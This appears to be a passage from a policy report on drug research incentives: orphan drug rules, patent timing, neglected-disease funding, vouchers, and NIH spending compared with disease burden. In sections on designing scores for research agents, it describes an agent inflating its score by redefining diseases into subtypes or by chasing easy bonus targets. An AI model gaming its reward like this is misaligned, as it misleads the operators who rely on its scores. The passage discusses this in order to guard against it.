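Yin estimated that at least a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for artificially divided diseases. About 10% of the total were trials that firms would have run anyway under a broader label. The other 15% were new trials, but for drugs with markets large enough not to need a subsidy. These figures are rough because the first result rests on six diseases and a direct comparison of rare and common diseases found no significant difference. Yin also attributed a similar number of drugs to genuinely better targeting.

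Targeting has become more common since then. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) describes a rise in designations for patients who share a biomarker, a measurable trait such as a mutation in a tumour. From 2009 to 2015, 16% of orphan approvals were for these subsets. Penn LDI's *Orphan Drugs and Precision Cancer Medicine* points out that such drugs may have small sales compared with their development costs, so they may need incentives as much as other rare-disease drugs do.

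Bagley and colleagues propose checking whether prescribing changed after an approval. They tried this with Humira, AbbVie's arthritis drug, using one large insurer's records. Spending on Humira for children with arthritis or Crohn's disease barely changed after the FDA approved it for them, perhaps because doctors were already prescribing it. For hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, spending in the data rose from $1.75 million in the year before approval to more than $10 million in the year after. This increase suggests that the research gave doctors useful information. Unchanged spending is harder to interpret, since insurers may have refused to pay.

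### The 2026 amendment and Medicare prices

The definition of a disease also determines which competitors exclusivity blocks. Doctors had used the drug amifampridine off-label for about 30 years to treat Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome, a rare neuromuscular disease. After it won orphan approval in Europe, its price there rose from $1,600 to $60,000 a year. In the United States, the FDA approved one version for adults and later another for children. In *Catalyst v. Becerra* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the adult version's exclusivity covered the whole disease and therefore blocked the approval for children.

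Congress overrode that decision in February 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* explains. Exclusivity now blocks the same drug only for "the same approved use or indication" within a rare disease. The change applies to past approvals too. (The same act renewed a voucher programme for childhood diseases; the next section explains how such vouchers work.)

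This is an improvement, because a firm can no longer keep out competitors who study patients it hasn't. But firms still gain from slicing, because they can collect tax credits and a separate seven years of exclusivity for each new use. That exclusivity may also be weaker than it looks, because doctors can prescribe a competitor's version off-label.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 requires Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, to negotiate prices for some of its costliest drugs, but exempts a drug whose only designation and approved uses are for one rare disease. A firm could therefore lose the exemption by studying its drug in a second rare disease. In 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases, starting with the prices that apply in 2028. Approval for a common disease still ends the exemption, which may discourage firms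 from testing whether a drug would help many more people.

### Why firms avoid long trials

The Act pays firms to study diseases with smaller markets, but it does little to change their preference for quick results. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before human trials begin, so each year of testing leaves them one less year of protected sales.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of two prostate cancer trials. A private company funded a three-year trial of a treatment for advanced cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial of a treatment for early cancer. If each treatment's patent term had started with its trial, the first would have had 17 years of protection left when its trial ended, and the second only two.

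Patients also want treatments sooner, so a preference for short trials isn't a mistake in itself. The trouble is that delay reduces a firm's reward faster than it reduces the benefit to society. Budish and colleagues compare two quantities:

firm's protected life = p × Σ (ηδ)ᵗ, for years t from d to L − 1

total useful life = p × Σ δᵗ, for all years t from d onwards

Here p is the chance of success, d is the number of years from invention to sale, and L is the length of the patent. The discount factor δ reduces the weight of later years, partly because a better treatment may have replaced the drug by then. The factor η is below 1 if firms are more impatient than society. Both sums shrink as d grows, but the firm's sum shrinks faster and reaches zero when d equals L.

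To test this, they matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. Trials usually have to show that a treatment helps patients live longer, so they take more time when patients survive longer. The registry had 17,679 trials for recurrent cancer, 6,083 for cancer that had not spread and 523 for prevention. Across types and stages of cancer, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

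Early cancer might be harder to study, so Budish and colleagues also looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers. For these, the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as blood cell counts that stands in for survival. If scientific difficulty explained the lack of trials, blood cancers with high survival rates should also have few trials. They didn't, and overall blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. This comparison assumes that the two kinds of cancer are otherwise similar. Their similar numbers of trials where survival was short, and a surrogate would save little time, support that assumption.

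Private trials also fell more steeply than public ones as survival rose. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and a further 4.4% drop for private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder, essentially all were publicly funded. Many trials had no recorded funder, so the exact gap is uncertain, but its direction matches the model's prediction.

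Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost a total of about 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends on the comparison with blood cancers.

The Orphan Drug Act slightly reduces firms' incentive to favor short trials, because its exclusivity starts at approval. If a drug for a rare cancer took 18 years to test, the firm would get seven years of protection instead of the two left on its patent. But a drug that took three years to test would still have 17 years of patent protection, and the tax credit covers the same percentage of both trials. A firm choosing between two rare diseases therefore still has good reason to pick the one with the shorter trial.

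### Giving a research agent a bonus for rarity

One way to get research agents to work on rare diseases is to multiply a project's score by 1.5 if the disease has fewer than 200,000 patients. The Act's record suggests that this bonus would change what gets studied, but that much of the extra work would go to rare cancers that many groups already study, such as pancreatic cancer, which would get the same bonus as a disease with no research at all.

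If the aim is to help people with neglected diseases, it would be better to measure neglect, which is more practical now than it was in 1984. Zheng and colleagues used two AI tools to determine whether each of their 159 conditions had an approved therapy. Two researchers then checked the answers and resolved the 18 cases where the tools disagreed. An operator could combine a condition's approval status with the number of trials under way to estimate N, the chance that nobody else would solve the problem soon.

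Giving diseases a further bonus because they are rare needs a different justification. Research on a disease with few patients usually has a small total benefit, B, and a ranking that maximises total health would not adjust B upward. An operator may still think it unfair for people to go without research because their disease is rare. That view is reasonable, but the operator should state it openly and decide how much total health to give up for it.

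Redefinition could be a bigger problem with agents than with firms, because an agent can propose dozens of disease subtypes in minutes. Suppose a project scores one point for every thousand patients it would help, multiplied by 1.5 if the disease is rare. A project on a disease with 300,000 patients scores 300. If the agent names a subtype with 150,000 patients but still counts the benefit to everyone with the disease, the project scores 300 × 1.5 = 450. A firm does the same thing when it wins approval for a small group and sells to a large one. If the operator counts only patients with the named subtype, the project scores 150 × 1.5 = 225, so narrowing the definition lowers the score.

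That rule fails close to the threshold. A disease with 250,000 patients scores 250, but narrowing its definition to cover only 199,000 of them raises the score to about 299. The operator can fix this by shrinking the bonus gradually as patient numbers rise, slowly enough that helping more people always scores higher. Using a list of diseases that someone else drew up beforehand, as Yin did, would also stop the agent from inventing categories.

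The operator must also avoid copying the firms' bias against long trials. An agent that earns credit only for results within a year would never choose the 18-year prostate cancer study. The operator should give the agent credit for benefits for as long as patients would receive them, and discount delayed benefits according to patients' interests rather than the length of a patent or grant.

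## Neglected diseases: research for people who cannot pay

The Orphan Drug Act can make a rare disease profitable because American insurers pay high prices. It does much less for sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that tsetse flies spread in rural Africa, because most patients are poor. The disease is almost always fatal without treatment. *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) reports that doctors in the late 1990s still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The maker of a safer drug had stopped producing it in 1995 because it was unprofitable. Production resumed in 2001, after doctors campaigned for it and another company found a profitable use for the drug in a cream for unwanted facial hair.

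Sleeping sickness is a neglected disease, meaning it mainly affects poor people and attracts little commercial research. Anyone who wants to direct research towards such diseases needs a way to identify them, which is harder than it sounds.

### The 10/90 gap

The best-known measure of this neglect dates from 1990, when the Commission on Health Research for Development compared research spending with early deaths. It found that less than 10% of the world's health research money went to the problems of developing countries, which had more than 90% of the burden of preventable mortality. This became known as the 10/90 gap.

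People now use the phrase "10/90 gap" for several different claims. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* describes the 90% as a share of the world's ill health, while *Climate change and health* describes it as a share of the world's population. These are different gaps, because a country's share of people can be very different from its share of early deaths.

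The original figure is also out of date. Viergever (2013) reports in *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed* that health research funding rose from $30 billion in 1986 to $240 billion in 2010. Heart disease, cancer and diabetes have also become common in poorer countries, so some research for rich patients can help poor ones too, if they can afford the results. Viergever accepts that the gap has changed but thinks it very much remains.

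A single ratio also says little about which disease to study. Viergever divided 2011 research funding by disease burden for a group of neglected diseases, and the results include these:

| Disease | Research funding ($ million) | Burden (million DALYs) | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leprosy | 8 | 0.006 | 1,401 |
| Dengue | 249 | 0.8 | 302 |
| HIV | 1,117 | 81.5 | 13.7 |
| Malaria | 596 | 82.7 | 7.2 |
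| Diarrhoeal diseases | 169 | 89.5 | 2.0 |
| Rheumatic fever | 1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

On this measure, leprosy is about 14,000 times better funded than rheumatic fever. But $8 million is a small research budget, and leprosy's burden is low partly because existing drugs cure the disease. Rheumatic fever looks neglected, although penicillin prevents it cheaply, so part of what's needed is better delivery of an old drug. Viergever argues that the need for research depends on the burden, whether new knowledge or products would reduce it, and what others are already doing. In the ranking formula, B should include both the burden and the usefulness of a new product, and N should include the work of other groups.

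### Counting new drugs

Another approach is to count the drugs that reach the market. In 2002, Trouiller and colleagues reported that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs marketed from 1975 to 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Campaigners quoted this figure for years.

The original count of 16 was probably too low. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated the count with the same method and found 32. They also found that five of the original 16 had not been approved in that period. But 32 is still 2.3% of 1,393, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion much.

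Cohen and his co-authors then used a broader list of diseases, which added children's HIV drugs, some vaccines and several other infections. They found 46 new products from 1975 to 1999, and 26 from 2000 to May 2009. They were disappointed by the 26, given how much funding had grown, but it is a higher rate per year. Splitting their figures by disease shows where the increase came from:

| Diseases | 1975–1999 | 2000–May 2009 |
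|---|---|---|
| HIV and malaria | 13 (0.5 a year) | 21 (2.2 a year) |
| All the others | 33 (1.3 a year) | 5 (0.5 a year) |

Outside HIV and malaria, the rate fell by more than half. Tuberculosis received about as much funding as malaria but got no new drugs. This is partly because a drug often takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and much of the new money had arrived only recently.

Pedrique and colleagues (2013) found that 37 of 850 new products from 2000 to 2011, about 4%, were for neglected diseases. These diseases made up 10.5% of the global burden, according to *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*. Of the 37 products, 25 were new uses or formulations of existing drugs, eight were vaccines or similar products, and only four were new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active molecule. All four were for malaria or diarrhoeal diseases. *Innovation in neglected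 tropical disease drug discovery and development* uses a narrower definition that excludes malaria and tuberculosis, and counts five products, none with a new molecule.

Both counts give every product equal weight, but a children's version of an old malaria drug could save more lives than a new molecule for a disease that already has a good treatment. People often quote the four new molecules as if the other 33 products hardly mattered, and a research agent that scored projects by chemical novelty would make the same mistake.

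### Who pays for the research

Spending on neglected diseases is easier to track than need. G-FINDER, an annual survey by the non-profit Impact Global Health, asks funders what they spent on research into products for these diseases. The group's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports a total of $4.17 billion for 2023, almost the same as in 2022 but nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of the money that went to specific diseases.

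| Disease | Change in funding, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | Down $143 million (10%), to a record low |
| Tuberculosis | Up $69 million (9%) |
| Malaria | Up $60 million (9%) |
| Bacterial pneumonia and meningitis | Down $30 million (61%), to a record low |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | Down $20 million (12%), to a record low |

Six diseases received less than $2.5 million each. Yaws, a disfiguring skin and bone infection, got almost nothing, and trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, got nothing. Tuberculosis research received $806 million, but governments had agreed at the United Nations on a target of $5 billion a year, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025).

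Governments supplied 63% of the total, a record low. Philanthropists, mainly the Gates Foundation, supplied $929 million, or about 22%, and companies supplied most of the rest. In 2017 Devex quoted a researcher on the survey as saying that two donors had supplied two-thirds of the money over the previous decade. So a few organisations largely decide which neglected diseases get studied.

Public funders also answer to their own voters. Viergever doubts that a national research agency can be expected to pay for work that matters globally but not at home. Devex reported in 2025 that about 90% of what rich countries spend on global health research goes to institutions in those countries. That money can still produce useful drugs, but scientists in the affected countries get little say over what it is used to study.

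Funding fell again in 2024, by nearly $97 million, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026). Then the United States, the largest government funder, cut much of its support. By March 2025 it had cancelled 80% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and it also ended hundreds of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene (ASTMH, 2025). Congress later refused to cut the NIH budget by about 40% and gave the agency $47.2 billion for 2026, slightly more than the year before, as *John Edward Fogarty* (2026) explains. The administration has asked for a 12% cut in 2027.

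Research already under way was disrupted even though the NIH budget was stable. Treatment Action Group's *2026 Report on TB Research Funding Trends* found that global spending on tuberculosis research fell from $1.2 billion in 2023 to about $1 billion in 2025. Its 2023 total is higher than G-FINDER's because the two surveys use different methods. The number of funders fell from 194 to 139. Disrupted US-funded trials paused for an average of 7.5 months, and at least five of them lost their South African sites. Stopping a trial halfway is especially wasteful because the funder has already paid for most of the preparation and may never get the answer.

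### A developer that picks the disease first

The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) is a non-profit that Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes founded in 2003. It is one of about a dozen product development partnerships, which combine donors' money with the compounds and factories of drug companies. DNDi starts with a disease and works backwards:

1. Doctors and researchers from affected countries describe the treatment they need. For sleeping sickness, this was a pill that a health worker could give in a village without a hospital.
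2. DNDi looks for compounds that might meet the description, including ones that companies have abandoned. It found fexinidazole, which a German firm had shelved in the 1980s, among several hundred old compounds.
3. DNDi and local partners run the trials, often in places with few roads or laboratories.
4. A drug company makes and supplies the product. For the sleeping sickness pills, this was Sanofi.

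| Treatment | Available from | What the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Melarsoprol | 1949 | Painful injections that kill about 1 patient in 20 |
| Nifurtimox and eflornithine | 2009 | Seven days of infusions and ten days of pills |
| Fexinidazole | 2018 | Ten days of pills |
| Acoziborole | 2026 | One dose of tablets |

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has most of the cases, registered acoziborole in June 2026. In the main trial, the drug worked in about 95% of patients with late-stage disease. The trial had no comparison group, which is a weakness, but patients rarely recover on their own. Fexinidazole was compared with the infusions in a trial and was slightly less effective, succeeding in 91% of patients compared with 98%. It was still useful because many patients live far from a hospital that can give infusions.

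DNDi's drugs account for only part of the decline in sleeping sickness. Countries reported nearly 40,000 cases in 1998 and have reported fewer than 1,000 a year since 2018. Most of that decline came before DNDi's pills existed, from screening villages and treating people with older drugs.

Most of acoziborole's value may come from preventing future epidemics. Sleeping sickness had nearly disappeared by the 1960s but returned when countries stopped looking for it, and a single-dose treatment makes it much easier to eliminate. If B, the benefit, is based only on this year's DALYs, the small number of current cases makes the drug look like a poor choice, so an operator would need to estimate the value of prevention separately. N is easier to estimate, because no company was likely to develop the drug on its own.

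DNDi's model has an obvious weakness, which is that it depends on donors. Funding for these partnerships fell for five years in a row to a record low in 2023, and the Gates Foundation cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter the following year. DNDi reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025. Anderson reports that Veronika von Messling, a senior German official, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" at a conference in Berlin but warned that good work would no longer guarantee them money. In *Global health is in crisis*, Pizarro (2026) argues for investing more in helping poorer countries develop their own treatments. Pizarro runs DNDi, so he has an interest in the outcome, but countries that pay for their own research are less exposed to budget decisions in Washington or Berlin.

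Donors have a reason to be choosy, because they pay DNDi before anyone knows whether a drug works and bear the cost if it fails. In Cohen's figures, partnerships sponsored 46% of new products for neglected diseases after 2000, up from 15% before. But some of those products might have found another sponsor, and the count doesn't include what each one cost.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

An advance purchase commitment leaves more of the risk with the firm. Donors describe a product and promise to buy it at a set price if someone makes it. The largest test was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion, and the scheme opened in 2009.

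The donors specified which strains a vaccine had to cover and how health workers had to be able to store and give it. A firm could then sign a ten-year contract to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund added another $3.50 to its early doses. Its share of the fund depended on how much it agreed to supply:

firm's share = (annual doses promised ÷ 200 million) × $1.5 billion

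A firm that promised 30 million doses a year would get 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, this covers about 64 million doses, or a little over two years of supply. If countries ordered all 300 million doses over ten years, the firm would receive $1,050 million in ordinary payments plus the $225 million, an average of $4.25 a dose. If countries didn't want the vaccine, the firm would earn nothing beyond some guaranteed orders in the first three years, so firms had a reason to make a vaccine that health ministries would use.

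In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report that the scheme helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the global average almost five years sooner for this vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The two vaccines differ in other ways, so the scheme may not account for the whole gap. Kremer also helped devise the idea of advance market commitments.

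The vaccines clearly did a great deal of good, but it is much less clear that the commitment led to new research. Doctors in the United States had used a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, and GSK and Pfizer had already nearly finished the two that first qualified. For those firms, the money mostly paid for factories and lower prices. The best evidence of new development is a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which qualified about ten years later at around $2 a dose. But donors had paid for some of its development directly, so the commitment was at most part of the reason it was developed.

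A commitment also requires the buyer to say in advance how good the product must be. That was possible for pneumococcus because a working vaccine already existed. For an HIV vaccine, donors would have to guess how effective a vaccine could be. If they set the standard too high, firms would not try, and if they set it too low, they might have to buy a vaccine that few countries want.

### A voucher for a faster review

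The priority review voucher costs taxpayers very little, at least directly. Congress created it for tropical diseases in 2007 and extended it to rare childhood diseases in 2012. It works like this:

1. A firm wins FDA approval for a drug for a qualifying disease. The drug's active ingredient must be new to the US market.
2. The FDA gives the firm a voucher along with the approval.
3. The firm can use the voucher on any later drug, such as one for high cholesterol. The FDA then aims to review that drug in six months instead of ten.
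4. If the firm has no use for the voucher, it can sell it to another company.

A drug that earns $600 million a year brings in $200 million in four months, and launching it that much earlier may also put it ahead of a rival. A voucher recently sold for $200 million, according to McGuireWoods' *Will Congress 'Give Kids a Chance' by Resurrecting FDA's Rare Pediatric PRV* (2026). The law firm calls this a new high, although AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015.

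The previous section's worked example shows how strong this incentive is. One hypothetical drug would earn only $20 million if approved, with a one in four chance of approval and trials that cost $60 million. With the current 25% tax credit, its expected profit was −$40 million. Adding a $200 million voucher to the earnings changes this to:

0.25 × (20 + 200) − 0.75 × 60 = +10

The voucher alone gives the firm an expected profit of $5 million, so the drug is now worth developing even if the firm never sells a dose. The law does not require the firm to supply the drug to the countries where people need it.

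The original law also required little new research. Novartis received the first tropical disease voucher in 2009 for a malaria drug that other countries had used for years. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics earned one for miltefosine, which India had approved in 2002 to treat the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. Knight sold the voucher for $125 million. In 2017 Congress changed the tropical disease rules to require at least one new clinical study in each application.

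Studies have found little sign that vouchers lead to new research. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reported that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development. The seven drug companies it interviewed said vouchers influenced their decisions, but these companies also benefit from the programme. In *Impact of the Priority Review Voucher Program on Drug Development for Rare Pediatric Diseases*, Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) found no change in how many new drugs started clinical trials, although drugs already in testing moved from the first phase to the second more often. This suggests the voucher helped firms continue with drugs they already had, as some of Yin's results suggested about the Orphan Drug Act. These studies covered only a few years, and a small effect would be hard to detect.

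By early 2026 the FDA had awarded 63 vouchers for drugs to treat 47 rare childhood diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). The programme had partly lapsed in December 2024. Congress renewed it on February 3, 2026, and the FDA can now award vouchers until September 30, 2029.

A firm that starts work on a new molecule today is unlikely to win approval by the 2029 end date, so it has to rely on Congress renewing the programme again. A firm with a drug in late trials can be much more confident of getting a voucher, but it probably needs the money less. The tropical disease voucher has no end date, which makes it more useful for starting research.

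A voucher's price mainly shows how much a company will pay to launch a profitable drug four months early. It would be just as high if every childhood drug that earned a voucher would have existed anyway. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026) nonetheless takes the high demand for vouchers as a sign that the programme continues to be effective. Congress has asked the GAO for a new study of whether each drug addressed an unmet need and how the faster reviews affect the FDA's workload, which should be more informative than the sale prices.

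In June 2025 the FDA launched a separate programme of Commissioner's vouchers, which firms cannot sell. A firm uses the voucher on the drug that earned it, and the FDA aims to finish its review in one or two months. Officials pick drugs that fit national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing, and no statute sets out the criteria. The FDA can therefore choose a drug for its public benefit, but a firm can't know years ahead that it will get a voucher, so the prospect of one is a weak reason to start a project.

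### Effort, a product or an approval

The three schemes reward different things:

| Scheme | What it rewards | Who pays if the research fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNDi | Effort on a chosen disease | Donors | Work can stop when donors leave |
| Advance purchase | A specified product that countries order | Mostly the firm | The buyer has to know what to ask for |
| Review voucher | An approval | The firm | The reward ignores how many people benefit |

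Paying for effort makes most sense when nobody knows what the answer will look like. It also suits small non-profits, which cannot fund ten years of work on a drug while waiting for a prize. A purchase commitment is better once the science is fairly settled and the problem is making enough doses. It also ties the reward more closely to social value than a prize does, because the firm has to make something that countries will use.

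Vouchers are the easiest to run, since the FDA has to decide whether to approve the drug anyway. But they are only loosely connected to need, because a company gets the same voucher for a drug that treats 500 children as for one that treats a million people with a tropical disease.

Operators face a similar choice when they reward a research agent. A fixed bonus for every drug candidate that passes a cell test would work like a voucher. The agent would look for candidates that were already close to passing, in whichever qualifying disease was easiest, and the operator would learn little about how many patients could benefit. Giving the agent a fixed budget for one neglected disease is more like funding DNDi. It keeps the agent working on that disease, but someone has to check from time to time whether the work is making progress.

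### Does AI change this?

AI could help most where there are few chemists and little money to test compounds. *The Role of AI in Drug Discovery in Africa* (Chibale, 2026) describes how H3D, the drug discovery centre Kelly Chibale founded at the University of Cape Town, started using AI with no expertise of its own. Working with the non-profit Ersilia, the centre adopted ZairaChem, a system trained on its past experiments on malaria and tuberculosis. ZairaChem predicts whether a new compound will be active in each of several tests, so chemists can avoid making ones that will probably fail. It needs little computing power, and the centre retrains its models every six months.

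H3D chose to work on malaria and tuberculosis before it had any AI tools. The tools made that work cheaper, and Chibale argues that AI can help African scientists set more of their own research agenda. This is plausible, but his essay describes the tools without giving figures for how many more good compounds they have found.

A few prominent examples suggest that commercial AI drug research has mostly focused on diseases other than neglected ones. Insilico Medicine's most advanced drug is for a scarring disease of the lungs, and Recursion, another AI drug company, works mainly on cancers and rare inherited diseases. Patients or insurers in rich countries can pay for treatments for all of these. AI lowers a firm's costs for every disease, so it doesn't by itself give the firm a reason to prefer malaria.

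A shortage of data is another obstacle. Africa has about 20% of the world's disease burden but hosted only 2.2% of clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. Chibale gives the example of efavirenz, an HIV drug that Zimbabwe adopted as a standard treatment in 2015. About 20% of Africans have gene variants that make their bodies break the drug down slowly, compared with as few as 3% of Europeans and Americans. The standard dose was too high for many Zimbabweans, and patients suffered serious side effects. An agent that learned only from the existing trials could pick the right disease and still recommend the wrong dose. Chibale warns that AI could reproduce existing inequities unless countries invest in their own data.

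Money for trials may be the hardest problem. PATH warns that many candidates for neglected diseases are reaching the expensive stage of human testing just as donors cut back. If agents produce more candidates, the queue for trials will get longer, and drugs don't help patients while they wait in it. An operator who wants to help with neglected diseases should therefore find out who will pay for the trial before starting the research. Agents could also work on making trials cheaper or more likely to succeed. H3D is already trying this by linking AI to the mathematical models researchers use to predict human doses before a trial.

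## Medical research funding compared with disease burden

Even within a rich country, research money is spread unevenly across diseases. Researchers have compared spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with Americans' disease burden since the 1990s. A prominent recent comparison is *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025), written by a committee of 16 experts for the National Academies, non-profit institutions that advise the US government.

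### How the comparison works

The committee found figures for both burden and NIH funding in 2021 for 59 disease areas. For each one it calculated:

ratio = NIH funding ÷ DALYs per 100,000 people

The 2019 figures in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) can be used to compare NIH funding with disease burden. Americans, a population of 328 million, lost about 5.02 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing progressively harder. That is 1,531 DALYs per 100,000 people. The NIH spent $112 million on COPD, or about $73,000 for each DALY per 100,000 people. It spent $3,037 million on HIV/AIDS, which had a burden of 127 DALYs per 100,000 people. The ratio for HIV/AIDS is therefore about $24 million, roughly 330 times as high.

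Dividing by total DALYs gives the same ranking, because the population is the same for every disease, and the results are easier to read:

| Disease | NIH funding, 2019 ($ million) | US burden (million DALYs) | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 488 | 0.025 | 19,500 |
| HIV/AIDS | 3,037 | 0.42 | 7,300 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 2,398 | 2.03 | 1,180 |
| Diabetes | 1,099 | 4.46 | 246 |
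| Ischaemic heart disease | 1,443 | 8.95 | 161 |
| Stroke | 350 | 3.83 | 91 |
| Psoriasis | 16 | 0.35 | 45 |
| COPD | 112 | 5.02 | 22 |

In the committee's own analysis for 2021, funding was low relative to burden for ischaemic heart disease, COPD, low back pain, neck pain, headaches, psoriasis, and gallbladder and biliary diseases. It was high for HIV/AIDS, dementias, birth defects, vision loss and digestive diseases.

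Which diseases count as underfunded depends on how researchers define "low" funding. Ballreich and colleagues fitted a line relating funding to burden across 46 diseases and looked for diseases far from it. On their line, a disease with ten times the burden gets only about 3.5 times the money, so a common disease like COPD looks less neglected than it does when measured by dollars per DALY. They singled out eating disorders, uterine cancer and psoriasis as underfunded, although all three received more dollars per DALY than COPD.

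### Eleven years of changes in burden

Ballreich and colleagues also checked whether funding followed changes in disease burden from 2008 to 2019, and found that it mostly didn't. The correlation between the change in funding and the change in burden was 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

| Disease | Change in share of US burden | Change in NIH funding, after inflation |
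|---|---|---|
| Drug use disorders | +58.2% | +25% |
| Diabetes | +8.5% | −21% |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | +4.3% | +352% |
| Lung cancer | −6.5% | +93% |
| HIV/AIDS | −39.8% | −19% |

The best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008, which explained 88% of the variation between diseases. Burden in 2019 explained 29%, and once the model included past funding, burden no longer had a statistically significant effect. The NIH often cites scientific opportunity as a reason for its choices, but Ballreich and colleagues doubt that the same diseases stayed the most promising for over a decade. They suspect that scientists who have built careers and laboratories around a disease help keep its funding in place.

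That seems plausible, but the study can't rule out some response to burden. In the full model, a disease whose burden grew by an extra 10% received roughly 5% more money. With only 46 diseases in the study, the true figure could be zero or close to 15%.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024) compared 27 diseases and found an even weaker link, with burden explaining less than 3% of the variation in funding. The two results probably differ partly because Ballreich and colleagues took logarithms, which reduces the influence of extreme cases such as HIV. Without logarithms, burden would explain about 12% of the variation in their data.

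### Companies and venture capital

Companies rarely publish what they spend on each disease, so the committee counted drugs in development instead. It used unpublished data from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre that produces the main estimates of global disease burden. The institute's researchers gathered data on 6,576 companies' drugs, used ChatGPT to match each use of a drug to a disease, and compared the totals with the US disease burden they expect in 2030.

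Cancer had a far larger share of drugs than of the disease burden, while cardiovascular disease, maternal and neonatal disorders, substance use and mental health had a smaller one. Within cancer, companies were developing relatively few drugs for lung, colorectal and prostate tumours. Neglected tropical diseases appeared to get too much attention only because the comparison used American patients, who seldom catch them.

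A count of drugs in development is a crude measure of investment, because a compound in early laboratory tests counts as much as one in a large trial. It also leaves out drugs already on the market, so a disease with good treatments can look neglected.

Venture capital firms supply about 10% of global investment in drug research and development, and nearly 30% of their deals in 2023 were for cancer. They often hope to sell a young company to a large drug firm, which gives them a reason to invest in diseases that large firms already work on. Tal Zaks, an investor and former chief medical officer of Moderna, said that his firm starts from "something new that gives us the opportunity to do something about it" rather than from need.

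### Why the money goes elsewhere

The National Academies committee attributed the mismatch to scientific obstacles and market forces. Some diseases, such as COPD, are poorly understood. COPD takes several forms, so one drug is unlikely to suit every patient, and researchers lack good animal models of it. Other conditions are hard to measure. About 51.6 million Americans live with chronic pain, but painkiller trials have to rely on patients' own ratings, which vary so much that a real benefit may not show up.

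The market can also discourage research on common diseases. Cheap generic drugs already help many people with heart disease, and a better drug would need a long, expensive trial before it could compete with them. By contrast, Medicare's drug plans must cover essentially every cancer drug, so they have little power to bargain over prices.

Antibiotics are an extreme case because doctors save new ones for infections that resist the old ones. The committee cites an estimate that a new antibiotic costs about $1.5 billion to develop and earns $46 million a year, so it would need more than 30 years of sales to match that cost. Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic against resistant infections but filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

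Public funders don't need to make a profit, but their spending also strays from disease burden, partly because nobody in the process has to consider it. Congress sets a separate budget for each NIH institute, and patient groups can influence these budgets by campaigning. According to the National Academies, neither Congress nor the institutes explicitly weigh burden or unmet need when they divide the money. Reviewers then score each proposal on its importance, its rigour and feasibility, and the team's expertise and resources. They may consider burden under "importance", but the criteria don't require it.

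### The recommendations and what followed

The committee's first recommendation was for Congress to fund a standing consortium of federal agencies to track unmet need. Every three years it would update a public database and report to Congress on each disease's burden, treatments and research funding. The National Academies suggest sorting diseases into four groups:

- no treatment exists
- a treatment exists but doesn't work well enough
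- an effective treatment exists but some patients can't get it
- everyone who needs an effective treatment can get it.

This would improve on the ratio because it separates diseases that need new drugs from those, like rheumatic fever, that mainly need better delivery of existing ones.

The committee also wanted funders to add disease burden and unmet need to their grant criteria, and it wanted the NIH to set up a searchable list of drugs that companies have shelved. It asked Congress to tie what public insurance pays for a new drug more closely to how much the drug helps patients.

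Congress does not appear to have created the consortium. The Peterson Center on Healthcare helped pay for the study, but the center's *Strategies to Better Align Investments in Pharmaceutical Innovation with Unmet Health Needs* lists the main recommendations without reporting any action on them.

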